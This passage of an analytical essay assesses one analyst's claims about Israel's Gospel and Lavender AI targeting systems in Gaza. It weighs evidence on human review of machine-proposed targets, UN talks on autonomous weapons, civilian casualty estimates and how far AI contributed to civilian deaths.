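The Post's investigation, published after this exchange, gives the most detailed account of the checks. Its sources said that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. When the war began, the requirement dropped to one, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. One person said that "in the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half" and that sometimes "they cut all the work".

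This suggests that the amount of review varied between units and over time. A second set of interviews now supports the account of the male-only check, although the sources in both sets are anonymous and could overlap. A five-hour review is more than a formality, so B.'s 20 seconds cannot represent the whole system.

Rosen's concern does not depend on the 20-second figure. She told Responsible Statecraft that people who approve a machine's targets may simply be rubber-stamping them, and may be unable to understand how it reached its results. She is right about that risk, but she also made a factual claim, that careful vetting was "just not being done". The later evidence supports this claim for some units at some times but contradicts it as a general statement.

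### The "wrong question" and the Geneva decision

Because people were in the loop in Gaza, Rosen concludes that the long debate on banning "killer robots" has focused on "the wrong question". She predicted in Just Security that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to Gospel, because such programs are "neither fully autonomous nor weapons systems".

The UN talks in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026 allow a test of this prediction. They produced a pledge to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the new rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as more talks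 without a firm commitment.

The new rules would probably not cover Gospel or Lavender. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that the draft text governments were discussing applies to systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. Gospel and Lavender help identify and select targets, but people approve the targets and carry out the attacks. If the new rules keep this definition, Rosen's prediction was right.

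A country could argue that a 20-second check is not real human intervention, which would bring the worst reported uses of Lavender closer to the draft's definition of an autonomous system. But a person still had to choose the bomb and launch the attack. The draft's requirement of "context appropriate human judgment and control" is the kind of standard Rosen wants for decision-support systems, but it applies only to the autonomous systems the draft covers.

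"Wrong question" is still too strong. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that autonomous weapons are now in use on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, so they also need rules. The campaign treats Israel's use of AI in Gaza as part of a broader problem with military AI. The UN has started a separate discussion of that problem under a General Assembly resolution of December 2025. Human Rights Watch prepared a briefing for the first exchanges, in June 2026, that leaves out autonomous weapons and calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Governments are now discussing Rosen's question but have not agreed to write rules on it.

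### Tactical pauses

Rosen writes, "If AI speeds up killing in war, decision-makers must slow it down." She wants militaries to use the time that AI saves for "tactical pauses", in which they review targets more carefully, take other precautions and consider alternatives to a strike. Her proposal does not depend on a treaty.

One of Abraham's sources objected that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". The staffing figures in the NZ Herald cast doubt on this. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the IDF's target factory early in the war. On 12-hour shifts, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about ten days, or five hours on each in a little over seven weeks. This is a best case, since not all of them were analysts and they also had Gospel's targets to check. But officers could have done this work before a suspect's name went into the tracking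 software, so the delay would not have meant losing a target who was about to escape. There is much less time to check strikes on rocket crews and other moving targets.

Human Rights Watch also gives a legal reason for slowing down, arguing that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping feasible precautions.

A harder problem for Rosen's proposal is that analysts need evidence to review. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. A longer check of many names on Lavender's list might have found nothing to confirm or refute their scores. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, so a serious review would have had to remove those names, leaving the IDF with far fewer people to attack.

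## How much of the civilian harm can be attributed to AI

Rosen links AI targeting to civilian deaths in Gaza, but she does not estimate how many of the deaths AI caused, and her wording changes over time. In December 2023 she wrote in Just Security that AI "may partially explain" the toll. In March 2024 she told the Carnegie Council that "we do not know the full extent" of its contribution. Eight days later, in her Responsible Statecraft interview, she said that the faster pace and larger pool of targets were "contributing to the enormous civilian harm". In September she made much the same claim without a qualifier in Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024).

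These statements are compatible because Rosen grew more confident that AI contributed to civilian harm but did not claim to know how much it contributed. If the officers' accounts of Lavender are even roughly right, some civilians died because of it, but the size of AI's contribution is much harder to establish.

### The civilian share of the dead

Rosen's main casualty figure comes from Yagil Levy, a sociologist at the Open University of Israel. In *The Israeli army has dropped restraint in Gaza* (2023), Levy compared the first three weeks of the war with four earlier air campaigns. Civilians made up about 40 percent of the dead in the 2012, 2021 and 2022 campaigns, and about a third in the May 2023 campaign. Between October 7 and October 26, 2023, they made up 61 percent.

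Levy started from the Gaza Health Ministry's list of 6,747 dead and counted women, minors and men of 60 or over as civilians, which gave 4,594 people, or 68 percent. He then subtracted a tenth of these to allow for people killed by Palestinian rockets that fell short, which gave his figure of 61 percent. This deduction is generous to Israel, since he removed the rocket victims from the civilian count but not from the total. Removing them from both gives 66 percent.

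The comparison with earlier campaigns is less certain. Levy took the figures for those campaigns from an Israeli research center that has ties to the intelligence community and sorted fighters from civilians itself. If the center was too quick to label men as fighters, part of the increase comes from the change of source. Rosen also describes the comparison too broadly, as one with Israeli campaigns "from 2012 to 2023", because Levy left out the 2014 war, which included a ground invasion.

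Rosen's other figure is the IDF's estimate that two civilians were killed for every militant, which makes civilians 67 percent of the dead. A spokesperson called this ratio "tremendously positive". The IDF and its critics therefore largely agreed on the civilian share at the end of 2023.

Rosen also writes that more civilians died in Gaza in two months than in nearly two decades of war in Afghanistan. This is almost certainly wrong for the Afghan war as a whole. *Big bombs have taken heavy toll in Gaza war*, a November 2023 New York Times article by Leatherby, reports that the United States and its allies killed about 12,400 Afghan civilians. Rosen's claim is borderline even against that partial count. The total toll in Gaza had just passed 18,000 when she wrote, and a civilian share of 61 to 70 percent would mean 11,000 to 12,600 civilians.

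The most important later evidence is a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the database names 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 of these people as dead, including 1,570 listed as "probably dead". The Health Ministry's death toll was then 53,000. Subtracting the 8,900 leaves 44,100 people, or 83 percent of the toll.

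This method treats everyone outside the 8,900 as a civilian, but the journalists' sources said that the database misses fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The method may also undercount civilians, because the ministry's total probably leaves out many of the dead. In *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, Mohr (2025) accused the outlets of five critical errors. But even if Israel had killed twice as many fighters as the database lists, civilians would still make up 66 percent of the dead, rather than 83 percent.

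The IDF confirmed that the database exists, and its first reply did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it told the Guardian that the figures were "incorrect", without giving its own. It has since accepted the Health Ministry's overall count, according to *Israel’s denial of the widespread killing in Gaza was a strategic choice* (Levy, 2026). The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about how many of the dead were fighters.

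| Basis of the estimate | Period | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex of the dead (Levy) | October 7–26, 2023 | 61% |
| IDF spokesperson's ratio of two to one | to December 2023 | 67% |
| Netanyahu's ratio of about one to one | to May 2024 | about 50% |
| Militants in the intelligence database (+972 Magazine) | to May 2025 | 83% |
| Israel's claim of 23,000 militants among 70,000 dead (Levy) | to early 2026 | 67% |

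The ministry had counted 74,809 dead by December 3, 2026, according to *الصحة* (2026), a report by the Palestinian news agency Safa. The ministry does not separate civilians from militants, but it says around half of the dead are women and children (ABC News, *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000*, 2026). If both that share and the database are accurate, roughly a third of all the dead were men who were not fighters.

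Those men matter for Rosen's argument because officers were reportedly supposed to discard any women on Lavender's lists. Levy's method counts every man between 18 and 59 as a fighter, so if a shopkeeper was killed because Lavender wrongly marked him, the 61 percent calculation would count him as a combatant. Only the deaths of his wife and children would raise the civilian share, so Rosen's best-known casualty figure cannot show how often Lavender mistook civilian men for fighters, which is the error she worries about most.

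### Rival causes

Rosen herself lists most of the other explanations. The IDF favors the one that Hamas fights from among civilians and runs its tunnels beneath their homes. This helps explain why so many civilians die in any war in Gaza. It doesn't explain as well why their share of deaths rose from about 40 percent to over 60 percent, since Hamas also fought from among civilians in the earlier campaigns.

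The IDF's targeting rules loosened in October 2023. The officers who described Lavender said the IDF accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander, according to Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024). These figures are upper limits and do not show how many people a typical strike killed.

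A later New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), supported the lower figure with a much larger group of witnesses, more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on October 7 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It also found that the IDF had removed its daily limit on the total number of civilians at risk, and that the high command had knowingly put as many as 100 at risk on a few occasions, according to Country News. The IDF replied that its methods consistently "adhere to the rules of law", as Daily Sabah reported.

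The bombs were also large and often unguided. Rosen cites a US intelligence assessment that nearly half of the munitions dropped on Gaza were unguided. In the first two weeks, 90 percent were bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds, according to Al-Quds's summary of the New York Times investigation. Leatherby writes that US officers fighting the Islamic State in Mosul and Raqqa often considered a 500-pound bomb far too large for most targets. The IDF says it needs heavier bombs to reach tunnels, but that would not explain their use against a junior militant in an ordinary apartment.

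Finally, the IDF attacked many people at home. A strike on a family house can kill a dozen civilians even when the software has identified the right man and he is inside. ReliefWeb's *Numbers of civilian deaths per airstrike in 2023 Gaza far higher* puts the average in October 2023 at 10.1 civilian deaths per casualty-causing strike. This was well above the average in earlier Israeli campaigns in Gaza, though only about half the figure for attacks in Mosul and Aleppo. Faster target generation can explain why there were more strikes than in those earlier campaigns, but not, by itself, why more people died in each casualty-causing strike.

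### Why the causes cannot be subtracted from one another

Rosen told Responsible Statecraft that permissive rules, broad definitions of a combatant and machine errors compound. Suppose a campaign without AI and under the old rules would kill 100 civilians. AI doubles the number of strikes, and looser rules double the deaths per strike. Either change alone raises the toll to 200, but together they raise it to 400. Removing the AI would prevent 200 deaths, and so would restoring the old rules. These add up to 400, more than the 300 extra deaths, because 100 deaths required both changes and are counted twice. Those 100 can't be attributed to AI or to the looser rules alone.

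The real causes were probably even harder to separate. To bomb junior militants' homes on a large scale, the air force needed both a list of the militants with their addresses and rules that permitted the strikes. The pace of the bombing also affected the choice of weapons. Two officers told The New York Times, according to Al-Quds, that heavy use of one-ton bombs had depleted the air force's stock of guidance kits by November, so pilots had to drop more unguided bombs. If AI helped sustain that pace, it contributed indirectly to the use of less accurate bombs.

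To measure AI's effect, a researcher would need the IDF's records of individual strikes, including whether software or an analyst first proposed the target, how long the review took, how many civilian deaths the planners expected, what bomb they chose and who died. The researcher could then compare software-proposed targets with analyst-proposed ones in similar neighborhoods under the same rules. Checking Lavender's 37,000 names against the 47,653 in the intelligence database would give a second estimate of Lavender's error rate. The hardest part would be deciding what the air force would have bombed without AI, which would remain a matter of judgment.

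Without such records, the best available evidence is the order of events, which suggests that the rules were the main reason for the early jump in the civilian share. The IDF was already using Gospel in 2021, yet civilians made up about the same share of the dead that year as in 2012. The order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths came on the first day of the 2023 war. According to Abraham's sources, officers received sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks later. Levy's data end on October 26, so most of the period he studied came before the reported decision to stop checking Lavender's output properly.

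Levy argues that the larger number of attacks cannot be the only explanation, because the civilian share should have stayed much lower if the army had kept its earlier standards. He counts AI among the causes, saying that rapid target generation further reduced the caution that human judgment used to provide. This is close to Rosen's view, but he treats AI as one factor alongside power targets, strikes on homes and higher limits on civilian deaths.

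Later changes in the death toll are harder to interpret. The share of women and children among newly identified deaths fell to 38 percent in April 2024, after Israel reduced its bombing, according to AP's *Women and children of Gaza are killed less frequently*. But data from the conflict tracker ACLED, reported by The Guardian (2025), indicate that about 15 of every 16 people killed after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025 were civilians. Neither figure comes with a record of how much the IDF was using AI at the time.

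Some experts object to making AI the center of the story. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that how the military uses these systems comes down to "human decisions". The technology reporter Brian Merchant says in the same article that AI gives militaries a rationale for violence they already wanted to commit. This is a useful correction to talk of killer algorithms, a phrase Rosen used herself, but it does not refute her causal claim. People decided to attack junior militants at home, but software may have determined how many such attacks they could carry out.

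The disagreement is sharper over responsibility. Rosen told the Carnegie Council that when nobody fully understands how a targeting decision was made, probably nobody will answer for it. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, there is no gap in legal responsibility, because the outcome can be traced to the people who choose the training data, the commanders who approve the system's use, and the officers who must verify each target. On this view, an officer who never looks at the evidence cannot escape blame by calling the machine a black box. This legal argument is persuasive, but Rosen is predicting what will happen in practice, and a prosecutor would still have to prove who knew what.

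### The case for precision and the drone comparison

Israeli officials say AI makes airstrikes more precise by improving estimates of civilian harm and reducing targeting errors. This is plausible, because a well-designed system could recognize a protected building faster than an officer, and planners could use the time saved to choose a smaller bomb or wait until a family had left.

The five-day campaign of May 2023 is the best example in the IDF's favor. In a speech, Herzi Halevi, then the IDF's chief, pointed to the campaign's lower civilian share and credited precise planning and better intelligence. Levy's account of the speech does not mention AI, but it shows that Israel could reduce the civilian share when it chose to.

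Rosen argues that AI could reduce civilian harm in principle "but it probably won't in practice", because the result depends on what commanders want from it. Levy's longer comparison supports her. Israel had better intelligence and more precision weapons in 2021 than in 2012, but the civilian share barely changed. He concludes that greater precision made the military bolder, so it attacked residential towers it would previously have left alone.

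Rosen goes too far when she says there is "no counterfactual I can imagine" in which AI saved lives in Gaza. A very high death toll does not show that every alternative would have been less deadly. Netanyahu's reported demand to bring down buildings when the approved targets ran out suggests an alternative that could have been deadlier. The stronger reply to the IDF is that accurate target selection protects few people when the approved target is a man at home with his family and the weapon is a one-ton bomb.

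Rosen bases much of her skepticism on the US drone program, whose supporters also promised that precise weapons would save lives. In her account, drones lowered the threshold for using force, so the United States used it in more places and for longer. Her example is the August 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. AI, she says, is increasing the pace and scale of killing.

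The comparison with the drone program works well for faulty intelligence, which neither a precise missile nor a fast algorithm can correct. It works less well for scale, because Israel was fighting a full war in Gaza and did not need new technology to make force politically acceptable. The drone program also complicates Rosen's call for slower decisions, because by her account its review process involved several intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, and still led to countless mistakes. She thinks that careful review does not prevent civilian deaths, but that having no such process is "a complete disaster".

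### Rosen's twelve questions

In March 2024 Rosen said that, as far as she knew, nobody had even asked the twelve questions in her December article. The Lavender report came out eight days later and addressed several of them. The table groups ten of the questions by subject and keeps her numbering.

| Subject | What has become public | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems Israel uses, how it built them and whether it can explain their output (1, 3) | The purpose of Gospel and Lavender, and a method that scores people by their similarity to known militants | The IDF confirms both systems but disputes Lavender's role; a Unit 8200 officer described the method publicly |
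| Number of targets and share approved (4) | 100 a day in 2021, half of them attacked; up to 37,000 people marked by Lavender | A former IDF chief gave the first figures on the record; the last comes from anonymous officers |
| Human review (5, 6) | Checks lasting from 20 seconds to five hours | Anonymous officers in two investigations; the IDF says analysts examine every target independently |
| Safeguards and error rates (2, 7) | About 10 percent of the names in one sample were wrong | Anonymous officers; no outsider has examined the sample |
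| Estimates of civilian harm (10) | A rough calculation from prewar population and evacuation rates | Two investigations broadly agree |
| Reviews after strikes and accountability (11, 12) | The IDF routinely failed to review civilian harm afterward | A New York Times investigation with more than 100 interviews |

The last two rows contain the most useful answers. Rosen asked whether Israel used AI to predict civilian harm and how it had tested the system. Abraham's sources described house-by-house estimates based on simple arithmetic. According to Daily Sabah's summary, The New York Times also found a "crude statistical model". These accounts are hard to reconcile with the official claim that AI was making the estimates more accurate.

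The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* quotes an officer who said there was "no supervising mechanism" to detect errors, and the New York Times investigation's findings match this account. If the army did not check whom it killed, it cannot know how often its software was wrong.

Rosen's other two questions were whether Israel fed intelligence from the United States or other allies into the systems (8) and how it had built lessons from earlier wars into the algorithms (9). The accounts described above cover neither. The first matters especially to the United States, because sharing intelligence could connect it to particular strikes.

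Most of these answers come from anonymous officers and journalists. Official disclosure would be more valuable here than for most weapons. In August 2024 Rosen pointed out that it is "virtually impossible to verify" from outside whether a military has used AI, because the software does not necessarily change the weapon's physical signature. Investigators can often identify a bomb from its fragments, but they cannot tell from them whether Lavender or an analyst proposed the target.

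She is right about individual strikes, although testimony and the IDF's own statements have established that Israel used these systems in the war. She later suggested that governments publish redacted versions of their AI procedures and share their legal reviews with allies. Those documents would show how a military is supposed to use its software, but only the records of a particular strike could show whether it had followed its procedures.
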